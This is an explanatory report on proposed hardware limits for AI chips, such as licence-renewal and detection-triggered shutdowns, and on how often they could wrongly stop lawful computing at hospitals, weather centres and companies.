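# Appeals and emergency overrides for AI chips that are wrongly throttled or shut down

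## How a chip can be made to slow down or stop, and where the proposals stand

A hardware limit is a function in a chip, or in its built-in software, that slows or stops the chip when a set condition is not met. Several researchers have proposed putting such limits into AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI systems, so that governments could still control the chips after they are sold. The condition might be that the chip has a valid permission file, is in an approved location or is not doing forbidden work. The same function could also stop lawful computing by mistake, and a hospital or a weather service would then need a way to get its machines running again, contest the decision and recover its losses. As of December 2026, these limits are published designs and not working features of AI chips, so most of what can be said about their mistakes comes from the designs,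 experiments with detectors and comparable systems in other fields.

### The chips, and why governments want control after the sale

An AI chip does a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The chip's firmware is low-level software, which the manufacturer installs, that starts before any other program and controls what the hardware will do. A digital signature proves who issued a file. The issuer makes the signature with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it, so a chip that carries the public key can recognise a genuine file without contacting anybody.

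Chips are easier to regulate than the other ingredients of an AI system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, governments can restrict who gets the chips, and FLOPs provide a rough measure of what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act already adds obligations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. But export controls apply when a chip is transferred, and Ansari points out that they include no way to check who uses it afterwards or to detect that a dealer in a third country has sent it on.

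A limit built into a chip would apply wherever the chip was taken. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes two uses for such a limit. Smuggled or stolen chips would stop working once their permission ran out, and regulators could withhold permissions more broadly if somebody discovered very dangerous capabilities in a new AI system. The second use would deliberately stop law-abiding organisations, who would find that harder to appeal than a shutdown made in error.

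Three invented, law-abiding operators illustrate the effects. An operator is the organisation that runs the chips, whether it owns or rents them. A hospital group has 64 chips that help its radiologists read scans. A weather centre has 1,000 and must finish its forecasts on time every day. A company has 5,000 and uses them to train and run AI models for its customers.

A hardware limit's trigger is the event that makes it act, and a false trigger slows or stops lawful computing. Some proposals use what could be called a renewal limit, which stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving. Others use a detection limit, which lets the chip run until a check fails or a sensor detects forbidden work. A renewal limit could wrongly stop the hospital group's chips if an official's server went down, and a detection limit could do so if a check misread where the chips were or what they were doing.

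### Limits that need renewed permission

Petrie's 2024 design is close to the simplest form of renewal limit, and he intended it to be delivered as a firmware update. It depends on a licence, a small signed file that lists the chip it belongs to, a serial number and an amount of work. The chip itself reads this file, which, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes, is unrelated to an export licence. Petrie measured work in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock, rather than in FLOPs, because every AI chip can count its cycles, the count closely tracks time in use, and he wanted to switch whole chips on or off without judging what they computed.

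1. At power-on the chip verifies that the manufacturer signed its firmware, so that nobody can load a version without the limit.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for an unused licence and tests it. The device number must match the chip, the serial number must be higher than any already used, the amount of work must be a sensible figure, and the signature must match the regulator's public key, which sits inside the firmware.
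3. If no licence passes, the chip returns an error message and does no computing until the operator supplies one.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records it as used and adds its cycles to the usage allowance, the work that the chip may still do.
5. The allowance falls as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for this sort of processor, would use that up in 500,000 seconds, a little under six days. Running continuously, each chip would need about 63 such licences a year, or roughly 4,000 for the hospital group, 63,000 for the weather centre and 315,000 for the company. Software would handle most of this. A regulator could also issue fewer, bigger licences, but these would take longer to run out when it has good reason to stop someone. Petrie leaves that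 balance to the regulator.

Some design details matter a good deal to honest operators. The chip should ideally hold several licences, so that work continues when one ends. Turning the chip off destroys whatever remains of the current allowance. If the chip compares two internal meters, Petrie suggests that it discard the remaining allowance when they disagree, because this may mean tampering. A faulty meter would presumably have the same result. He also worries that operators could hoard licences to outlast a shutdown. He proposes attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report about its own state, to show that earlier licences are spent before the regulator issues more. This rule would also limit the reserve that a hospital could keep for emergencies.

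*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a second design, which moves the check from firmware into the circuitry because an attacker with physical access to a chip might defeat a single firmware check. Thousands of small "security blocks" would be scattered across each chip, each guarding an essential piece of logic, such as addition or data routing. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. The block produces a random number, which the operator sends to whoever grants permission, and the operator receives a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the licence's signature and raises its own usage allowance, which starts at zero at every power-on and falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the guarded logic stops. Petrie chose this deadman's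 switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

After a power cut, the hospital group's chips could restart under the firmware design using spare licences in their own memory. Under the later security-block design, they would restart at zero and need fresh signatures before doing any work. Staff could not handle those signatures by hand. In one of Petrie's calculations, each of a chip's thousand blocks takes two licences a day, which comes to 128,000 signatures a day for 64 chips. Under the firmware design, by contrast, Petrie allowed that an operator whose chips have no network connection might, at the simplest, email the regulator a list of device numbers.

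A fault in any part of the chip spoils the whole computation, so a thief would have to defeat most of the security blocks without damaging the chip. For the same reason, a lawful operator needs all of the blocks to work. Petrie concedes that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use, but replies that chip designers already control such flaws in the many other ready-made circuits they build in. That is a fair answer for manufacturing defects, but it does not cover a block that works correctly and receives no licence.

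Chipmakers have sold something similar for commercial reasons. Under Intel's On Demand scheme, customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. The scheme shows that chips can read licences in ordinary business use, but the licences are for extra features, and a missing one does not cut off a customer's existing work.

### Limits that act on a detection

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a challenge and timing the signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would suffice, at a cost below $1 million over several years. The check restricts the chip only when combined with "region locking", which disables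 functions on a chip that cannot confirm its location.

**Workload.** A workload classifier is a program that guesses from power draw or activity counters what kind of computing a chip is doing. Researchers have built classifiers that detect AI training in cloud data centres, and their error rates would determine how often lawful work was stopped. Here too, the output has no effect on the chip until someone connects it to an enforcement step. Nvidia shipped a limit of this type outside the AI market in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on gaming graphics cards. The limit had to distinguish mining from other work. Petrie thought his licence scheme would probably be easier to build because it doesn't need to identify the type of work.

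**Networking.** Training the largest models takes many chips that exchange data quickly, so one proposal would keep links to chips outside an approved group below one gigabyte a second. This cap fits neither category well, since it applies all the time rather than only after a particular event. It should worry the weather centre most, because large simulations also run across many chips. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what cap would prevent frontier training and still permit legitimate high-performance computing.

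**Tampering.** Some designs would have a chip permanently blow microscopic fuses when its sensors indicate a physical break-in. This is the worst trigger for appeals because no later ruling can restore the chip. A panel that found the trigger was false could award only money or a replacement.

Renewal and detection overlap in practice. If an inspector found chips missing from a data centre, the regulator in Petrie's proposal would stop issuing licences for them, and the operator would see any error in the inspector's inventory as an expired licence.

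### Who would hold the keys

Whoever holds the private key that signs licences decides which chips run. Petrie argued in 2024 that this should probably not be the chipmaker, which has a conflict of interest because refusing licences to its own customers brings bad publicity. He proposed that a regulator decide on licences and sign them, and that the chipmaker distribute them from its existing servers. Under the firmware design, the chipmaker would still have a good deal of power because it signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key. It could release a new version that checks licences against a different key or doesn't check them at all. The 2025 design prevents this by wiring the public keys permanently into the circuit.

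In international proposals, a higher authority holds the licensing key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a national regulator or a treaty body set FLOP quotas and issue time-limited licences. Petrie suggested that several regulators, perhaps two thirds of an approved list, might have to sign each licence, so that one stolen key would not be enough to forge one. This rule would also make it harder to help an innocent operator. With nine regulators, six would have to sign, so four that did not respond could keep the weather centre offline. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the open questions for such schemes. Petrie also notes that the chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

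Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political. A single holder of the off-switch would have leverage over every country that uses the chips, and many states would not accept that. Others have proposed spreading the authority among independent jurisdictions, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that production systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" means that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and "speculative" means that it is only a concept.

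| Mechanism | What it could do to a chip | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Nothing by itself; it reports a guess | Currently deployable with cooperative cloud providers; near-term against evasion |
| Location checks | Nothing by themselves; they report a position | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| On-chip metering | Nothing by itself; it counts the work | Requires R&D |
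| Network limits in the chip | Slow its links to other chips | Speculative |
| Hardware off-switches | Stop it when permission runs out | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Slow or stop it when someone withholds a licence | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
| Signing by several governments | Block a training run until the required parties sign | Speculative |

Monitoring tools could be in use soonest, and tools that stop a chip are further off. This conflicts somewhat with Petrie's 2024 estimate that a firmware limit could reach existing chips within a year. They differ partly because Ansari took the more conservative view wherever sources disagreed, while Petrie was describing a version that he admitted would not survive skilled physical attack. Petrie also called his timetable rough, because the details of the chips are not public.

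### The position in December 2026

Nvidia said on 30 November that certain overseas cloud providers specialising in AI must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia has announced no functions for the tool beyond verifying identity and location. Wccftech reported that it covers more than 100,000 chips and began as an opt-in service. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for providers that fail to comply. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia wrote that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches" and pointed out that they are used in CT scanners, MRI machines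 and air-traffic radar systems. Nvidia has sales to protect, but its examples show that some of these chips do work that cannot be delayed.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would also require a way to locate chips, not to stop them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That text gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require, on exported chips, a mechanism for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". On-site audits, sworn statements from companies or location signals from the chip could all meet this requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that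 Nvidia staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

In November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). Congress was still considering the measure on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted the head of an advocacy group, who gave at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. That figure is a campaigner's guess, but defence bills nearly always pass.

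A separate Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it requires export licences for advanced chips going to data centres that sell a certain amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other places, or with parent companies there. The licence is a legal permission for a transaction, so a data centre without one would face legal consequences, but its chips would keep running.

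Only one current American initiative could stop a chip. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review. This would be a renewal limit if the licences expire, but a milder restriction if each chip checks its licence only once. Foster's outline does not specify which would apply, who would sign the licences, or what a hospital should do if a valid licence fails to arrive.

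## How lawful computing gets stopped by mistake, and how often

A hardware limit could stop lawful work even when a licence arrives on time. A chip's meter could give a wrong reading, an official register could list the wrong owner, or a workload classifier could mistake a weather simulation for AI training. The limit could also work as designed and still block lawful users. The operator needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. Proof of what the chips were computing could help a hospital whose chips a classifier has flagged, but not one whose licence server has gone down.

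Researchers have published error rates only for workload classifiers. Ansari gives none for licence renewal, location checks or tamper sensors, so the renewal, measurement and record failures described below are inferred from the designs.

### Failures of renewal, measurement and records

A renewal limit depends on a signing service, and one that works 99.9% of the time is still down for almost nine hours a year. The size of the licences determines how many chips a breakdown would stop. In Petrie's firmware design, the example licence lasts a little under six days. If the chips held no spares and their licences ran out at different times, a one-day breakdown would stop about one chip in six, or roughly 170 of the weather centre's 1,000. That is probably enough to halt a forecast that runs across all of them. Petrie's later design would be more fragile. In the calculation where each security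 block uses two licences a day, a twelve-hour breakdown would stop every chip without a reserve.

A power cut has a similar effect, because switching a chip off destroys what remains of its usage allowance. If the power failed at a random moment, the average chip would be halfway through its licence and would lose about three days of permitted use. The company with 5,000 chips would then have to request up to 5,000 licences ahead of schedule, which might look suspicious to a regulator worried about hoarding. The remedy in all these cases is to deliver the missing licence quickly, since nobody disputes that the operator is entitled to it.

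Meters can also go wrong, and there is some evidence of this from chips in daily use. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analysed a month of readings from Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a US government research centre with 7,168 AI chips called GPUs. Some readings were physically impossible, such as a chip being busy more than 100% of the time. The researchers suspected that a counter had run past the largest number it could store. Fewer than one record in a million had this fault, but Perlmutter samples its chips every ten seconds. If every chip were busy, a rate of one in a million would produce about 60 impossible readings a day for each quantity measured.

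The faulty readings on Perlmutter did no harm, because the researchers deleted them. The same fault would matter much more in a chip that, as Petrie suggested, discarded its allowance whenever two internal meters disagreed. A tamper sensor could presumably misfire too, for example after rough handling during delivery. An operator with a faulty meter or sensor needs somebody to test the chip and then reset or replace it, because a ruling that the work was lawful would not repair the part, and the chip might stop again the next day.

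Records can be wrong even when every sensor works. The hospital group might buy second-hand chips that the register still lists under a previous owner whose licences the regulator has withdrawn. The weather centre might move before anyone updates its approved address. A sales contract or delivery note should settle such cases, but the operator would first have to find out that a record was the problem.

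A chip can fail a location check even when its records are correct. Network congestion can only lengthen a chip's reply time, so the chip may appear farther away than it is. Suppose a rule requires a reply within 10 milliseconds. A chip in the same city as the server would fail if congestion stretched its reply to 12 milliseconds. A second attempt when the network is quieter would normally succeed, unless the chip locked itself after the first.

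### Limits that catch more than the law forbids

Lawful work sometimes stops even when the records and readings are all correct. Suppose the hospital group uses its 64 chips at night to train a model that finds tumours in scans. A classifier that reported this as AI training would be right. If the limit stopped all training by operators without a developer's licence, it would stop the hospital's training, even though the law was aimed at far larger models.

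Existing classifiers could not tell the hospital from a leading AI company. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) builds and tests a classifier that detects whether a chip is training a model, but does not estimate how large or dangerous the model is. Size would distinguish the two quite easily. If the hospital's chips were Nvidia H100s, each could do at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in AI training. All 64 running nonstop at that peak would need about five years to reach the 10^25 operations at which the EU's AI Act adds obligations. A limit triggered by the type of work would therefore stop the hospital on the first night, even though its total work would be far too small to trigger a limit based on size.

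Fixing this kind of error requires changing the limit or giving the operator a standing exemption. Restoring the chips once would not be enough, because the same trigger would stop the hospital's training again the following evening.

### What detectors get wrong

Researchers build a workload classifier by recording chips doing known kinds of work and letting a program find patterns that distinguish one kind from another. The classifier's false-positive rate is the share of lawful cases it wrongly flags, so the rate depends heavily on which lawful cases the researchers recorded.

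Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They recorded power draw, temperature, memory use and six other readings once a second, and their classifier labeled each 30-second window as training or other work. Across all the jobs, some of which were training disguised as other work, it caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the rest. It was 100% accurate on undisguised work from chip models it had already seen examples of.

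We can learn little about a weather centre from either figure. Only 185 of the runs were neither training a model nor using a trained one, and only 65 of those were scientific computing, such as simulations of many bodies moving under gravity. The others were mostly cryptocurrency mining, video work and idle chips. Even if the classifier had labelled all 65 correctly and the runs were independent, a true error rate of up to about 4.5% would still be statistically plausible. The runs were not independent, because all 185 came from fewer than twenty programs. When Rahman and Tajdari left one whole kind of undisguised work out of the classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 97.6%. They acknowledge that real data centres run a wider variety of work, and that their data lacks, among other things, data-processing pipelines and models that serve many users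 at once.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried a cruder test, which measured only how much arithmetic a chip did for each byte moved to or from memory. On one type of H100, 101 of 286 set-ups that did no training fell within the range typical of training. Some of these were image-recognition models processing many pictures at once, which is similar to what the hospital group's chips do when they read scans. Rahman and Tajdari used the result to argue that a detector should follow the readings over time. A regulator that used the cruder test instead would stop far more lawful work.

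The error rate also depends on who sets the classifier's threshold. The classifier estimates the probability that a chip is training a model, and the limit takes effect when that probability reaches the threshold. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a regulator would choose a low threshold to avoid missing any training, and that a cloud provider would choose a higher one to avoid flagging its customers. The same work on the same chip could therefore be stopped under a regulator's threshold but allowed under a cloud provider's.

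In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a newer Nvidia chip, instead of relying on the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier sorted these into training, use of a trained model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. The 25 kinds of non-AI work included sorting, multiplying matrices and leaving the chip idle. Most were short test routines run in a loop, so they resemble pieces of a scientific program more than a complete one. Gargiulo and Kulp say they have not established whether the method works on other chips.

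A later study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), tested how well the classifier carried over to other work. Kimpson used the published recordings to rebuild two versions of it, then applied both to new recordings from an H200. The new recordings captured a language model processing the user's prompt separately from it generating the answer.

| Version of the classifier | Text generation flagged as training | Prompt processing flagged as training |
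|---|---|---|
| Built from ordinary recordings only | 0% | 2.4% |
| Built from ordinary recordings and disguised training | 0% | 100% |

The second version was better at catching disguised training, but it also flagged every window of prompt processing. Its false-alarm rate across both kinds of lawful work averaged only 16.7%, because Kimpson had recorded more text generation than prompt processing. It therefore passed his acceptance test, which allowed up to 20%. An operator given only the average would not have known that the detector flagged prompt processing every time.

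These results have limits. The prompt processing came from one run of 170 windows with a small model. Kimpson's equipment also differed from the original, and his rebuilt classifier reached 91% accuracy on the original recordings, below the published 97%. But a third classifier, which he built to the published design using recordings from his own chip, also flagged all the prompt processing. A classifier trained on examples that included prompt processing flagged only 4% of it.

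In Kimpson's main proposal, the operator instead declares what its chips will do, an inspector records that work, and the detector flags anything that looks different. With complete recordings, the detector raised no alarms during about half an hour of text generation and one during 8.35 hours of idling. The text-generation test was too short to establish much, and its result is statistically compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour. If one alarm per 8.35 hours were typical for an idle chip, the hospital group's 64 chips would together produce about eight an hour while idle.

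This approach suits an operator who does the same few things every day, but it would suit a research centre poorly, because people there constantly write new programs. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, as he intended, since an alarm means only that the work differs from the declaration. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but does not prove a breach. The comparison fails if the alarm automatically triggers a hardware limit, because the chip would stop before anyone had investigated.

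Power readings from a whole building can also lead to false alarms. Large training runs alternate between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, and this rhythm shows up in the power supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre's electricity use and tested three decision rules for detecting training. The rules perfectly separated simulated training from simulated use of a trained model. But when each rule was set to give 1% false alarms, all three flagged each of five loads that were not training in at least 97% of the recordings.

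Two of these loads did most of the arithmetic of training without producing a model. The other three are more worrying for an innocent operator: a non-AI program with a similar repeating cycle, user requests arriving at regular intervals, and a power controller switching up and down. The researchers also found a slow oscillation in measurements from a real Nvidia A100, which they attribute to the chip's own power management. They expect it to fade relative to training in a large facility, because the controllers on separate chips are not synchronized.

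The simulation does not measure how often real data centres run such loads. But it shows that a better algorithm would not solve the problem, because a program that has only power data cannot distinguish two jobs that draw power in the same pattern. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that power monitoring alone could not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study had measured the false-positive rate. The later studies have begun to measure it, but none reports a test on a complete weather model.

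A quoted error rate therefore holds only for the work used to calibrate the detector. A regulator that advertised a 1% rate would need to name the programs it was measured on, and operators running other programs should expect a different rate. Kimpson and colleagues recommend calibrating on the facility's own recordings, made while no training is running. This takes some care. When Kimpson calibrated on about four minutes of text generation from one day, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

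### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when almost everybody is obeying the rules. Suppose that a computing service handles 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are unlawful. The number of unlawful jobs is invented, but the total is realistic. Cankur and colleagues counted 75,703 jobs on Perlmutter in one month, so it would reach 100,000 in about six weeks. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates applied to whole jobs, the result would be:

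| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful jobs | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Lawful jobs | 3,057 | 96,843 | 99,900 |
| All jobs | 3,156 | 96,844 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 3,156 alarms, about 3%, are correct. At Perlmutter's rate of jobs, a limit that acted on every alarm would stop about 75 lawful jobs a day at a single research centre. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, 97.4% of the alarms were correct. The classifier is the same, but training made up 62% of their runs, compared with 0.1% of the jobs in the example.

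The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the number of unlawful jobs, which nobody knows. It would be about a quarter with 1,000 unlawful jobs and about 0.3% with 10. For half of the alarms to be correct with 100 unlawful jobs, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.1%.

The calculation also applies the published rates to whole jobs, although those rates are for 30-second windows and an hour-long job contains 120 of them. If errors occurred at random and one flagged window were enough to stop a job, about 98% of lawful hour-long jobs would stop. In practice, errors would probably cluster, with a detector flagging some lawful programs nearly every time and others hardly ever. The true rate for whole jobs could be higher or lower than 3%, and Rahman and Tajdari's results don't show which.

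A sensible system would wait for several flags before it acted. Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows looked wrong. Kimpson and colleagues went further and added up the evidence from five-minute windows over a whole day. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, acting on any single flag would lead to false accusations against about 94% of innocent facilities every day. The cumulative rule reduced this to 3 in 2,000, in simulations where the innocent facility behaved as their model assumed. Waiting is very effective against random errors, but it does little for a lawful program that resembles training in every window, because more evidence only strengthens the wrong conclusion.

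A second detector could screen out most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made completely independent mistakes, it would confirm 98 of the 99 correct alarms and only about 94 of the 3,057 false ones. About half of the remaining alarms would then be correct, up from 3%.

Real detectors are unlikely to be that independent, because a feature of a lawful job that triggers a false alarm in one often does the same in the others. All three of Kimpson and colleagues' rules flagged the same five harmless loads. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms and judged the rest independently, only about 6% of the alarms that both raised would be correct.

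The second check would need to examine something different. On Perlmutter, 44% of jobs used only the chip's double-precision units, which do very accurate arithmetic that AI training seldom needs. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings do not include the activity of those units, so a check that measured it might clear many scientific jobs. It would be less useful for the 18% of jobs that used both double precision and the tensor units, the circuits that most AI work depends on. Evidence from outside the chip, such as the operator's records of a job, would be even more independent, but examining it takes people and time.

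### How one chip can stall a large job

A false trigger on a single chip can delay thousands of others. In the largest training runs, every step waits for the slowest chip, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, so merely throttling one chip would slow the rest. Large simulations often have the same weakness, because each chip needs its neighbours' results before it can continue.

Suppose that each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misfiring on any given day. This rate is an assumption, since nobody has measured one. At this rate, a single chip would misfire about once in 274 years, but a job that depends on all of its chips stalls if any one of them misfires. With *n* chips and a daily probability *p*, the chance of at least one stall in 30 days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(30*n*). The table gives this chance for the three operators, along with the results for rates ten times lower and ten times higher.

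| Daily chance that a chip misfires | Hospital group, 64 chips | Weather centre, 1,000 chips | Company, 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 26% | 78% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17% | 95% | Almost certain |

At the middle rate, the company would have a misfire every 20 days on average, the weather centre every 100 days, and the hospital group less than once every four years. A regulator that tested a limit on a few dozen chips for a month would very probably see no problem, though the company might discover one within weeks.

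Even the middle rate could be hard to meet under Petrie's later design, which requires every security block to keep working. If a chip had 1,000 blocks that failed independently, each could misfire at most about once in 100 million days.

The calculation covers only faults that affect chips separately. A breakdown of the licence server would hit all three operators at once, and the hospital group's small size would not protect it. The calculation also assumes that each operator runs one job across all of its chips, which is often untrue. About 85% of the jobs on Perlmutter used a single group of four chips. At the middle rate, a one-hour job on four chips has less than a two-in-a-million chance of being interrupted by a limit. The risk is therefore concentrated in the biggest jobs. Among lawful users, the weather centre perhaps has the most to lose, because a late forecast is worth little.

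Operators of large clusters already expect some chips to break. They save copies of their work as they go, replace the faulty chip and restart from the last copy. A false trigger could be harder to recover from than a broken chip, because a licence works only on the chip it lists, and a spare would need its own licence before it could take over.

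## Grace periods and gradual slowdown

Designers have to choose whether a triggered chip stops at once, keeps running for a set time (a grace period) or slows down in steps before it stops (graduated throttling). Every extra hour of running helps an operator hit by a false trigger, but it also helps a smuggler, since nobody yet knows which of the two is running the chip.

### The unused allowance is already a grace period

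A renewal limit includes a grace period even if its designer never planned one. The chip can keep running without the regulator until its usage allowance runs out, so a licence server outage does harm only if it outlasts the allowance. Petrie gives no clock speed, but his example licence would last 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second and slightly less at two billion.

One spare licence guarantees every chip a buffer of at least 6.8 days, and two guarantee at least 13.6 days. The table shows the share of chips that would have stopped by the end of an outage if their licences ran out at different times and the operator had replaced each spare as soon as a chip started using it.

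| Length of outage | No spare licence | One spare | Two spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 15% | None | None |
| 3 days | 44% | None | None |
| 7 days | All | 3% | None |
| 14 days | All | All | 6% |

These percentages understate the harm to a job that needs all of its chips. With no spare licences and evenly spaced expiry dates, the weather centre would lose one of its 1,000 chips every ten minutes, so a forecast running across all of them would fail almost as soon as the server did. The company would lose its first chip in about two minutes and the hospital group in about two and a half hours. One spare licence per chip would protect all three for nearly a week and costs the operator almost nothing.

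On existing chips, a shortage of memory might force the regulator to allow a long buffer. Petrie suggests recording used licences in eFuses, which a chip can blow only once, and thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse and the chip had 100 left for a five-year working life, each licence would have to last at least 18 days. For chips without suitable memory, he suggests that the chip instead request a fresh signature from the regulator at every start-up. That closes the security gap, but a chip that restarted during an outage would have no buffer.

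The later security-block design also starts from zero at power-on, and there Petrie discusses outages directly. He recommends licences that last for days, so that operators have time to find another way to reach the regulator, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. He estimates that the chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers. If that is the figure for each chip, the company's 5,000 chips would need about 50 megabytes, which fits on any memory stick.

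The courier would have to make two journeys, because each licence has to match a number that a block has already generated. If the chips lost power before the licences arrived and generated new numbers, the licences would be useless. If a server failed at six on a Friday evening and nobody noticed until eight on Monday morning, 62 hours would pass before the courier set out, so the buffer would need to be at least about four days. The twelve-hour licences implied by one of Petrie's other calculations would have run out on Saturday.

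A chip can run without renewal only as long as its shortest-lived block. Petrie recommends mixing several block designs so that no single flaw defeats them all. One design uses a stored secret instead of cryptography and would run on monthly licences, with about 100 of them covering five years. A chip that combined these blocks with ones needing daily renewal would still stop after a day if it wasn't renewed. Each restart also uses up a monthly licence, so a site that restarted its chips twice a month would get through 100 in a little over four years.

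An operator who learns of an outage early can make the remaining allowance last longer. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, so a chip with three days of allowance left would last six at half the clock speed. Switching idle chips off would destroy their allowance. The security blocks count operations instead, so the hospital group could pause its overnight research and keep the remaining allowance for scans.

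A grace period helps when the server doesn't reply, but it may not help when the server sends a wrong answer. Windows computers regularly checked with Microsoft's servers that their copy of Windows was genuine, and Microsoft had designed the check so that a computer passed if no reply came. But for most of a day in August 2007, the servers classed genuine copies as counterfeit. Computers running Windows Vista lost some features, and those running the older Windows XP displayed warnings. Microsoft said the fault affected fewer than 12,000 computers.

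Petrie's designs avoid this failure because the regulator has no "off" message to send by mistake. It can only withhold the next licence, and the chip keeps whatever it has already received. But some of his safeguards would weaken that protection. A chip could discard its allowance when two meters disagree, and it could also contain circuits that reset the allowance to zero if they detect a voltage glitch, a disturbance in the power supply that attackers use to make a chip skip a check. If a faulty power supply set off those circuits, the hospital group could lose its work in progress even with a month of spare licences. With licences stored in the chip it could at least restart, but the security blocks would need new ones.

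### What the buffer costs the regulator

The same buffer delays a justified stop, so Petrie treats stockpiling as an attack. The importance of this delay depends on how many chips an operator has. The table compares the computation each operator could do with one 6.8-day licence per chip, at an H100's peak speed, with the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The last row shows a cluster of 100,000 chips, the scale that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* associates with the most advanced models.

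| Operator | Chips | Work done in 6.8 days, as a share of 10^25 operations | Time to do 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 64 | 0.4% | 181 days |
| Weather centre | 1,000 | 6% | 11.6 days |
| Company | 5,000 | 29% | 2.3 days |
| Very large AI developer | 100,000 | 588% | 2.8 hours |

All of these figures assume nonstop work at peak speed, which no operator achieves. Even so, the gap between the hospital group and the largest developer is too wide for one grace period to suit both. A one-week grace period would be harmless if given to the hospital group, but it would let the developer finish several models of regulated size.

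A regulator could instead limit the amount of work an operator may do before the next renewal, which would determine how long the operator could run. The last column gives the length of each operator's buffer for a limit of 10^24 operations, an arbitrary figure. With that limit, the hospital group could survive almost any outage. The company would have 2.3 days, slightly less than the 62 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, so the regulator would need staff on duty at weekends. A large developer could get around this rule by posing as many small operators. To prevent this, the regulator would have to know who really controls each chip, and the register it relied on could be wrong.

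Petrie's attestation rule against stockpiling could also allow a fixed reserve. The chip's signed report would show that it holds no more than one or two unused licences. That would limit the delay to a known number of days while still covering most outages.

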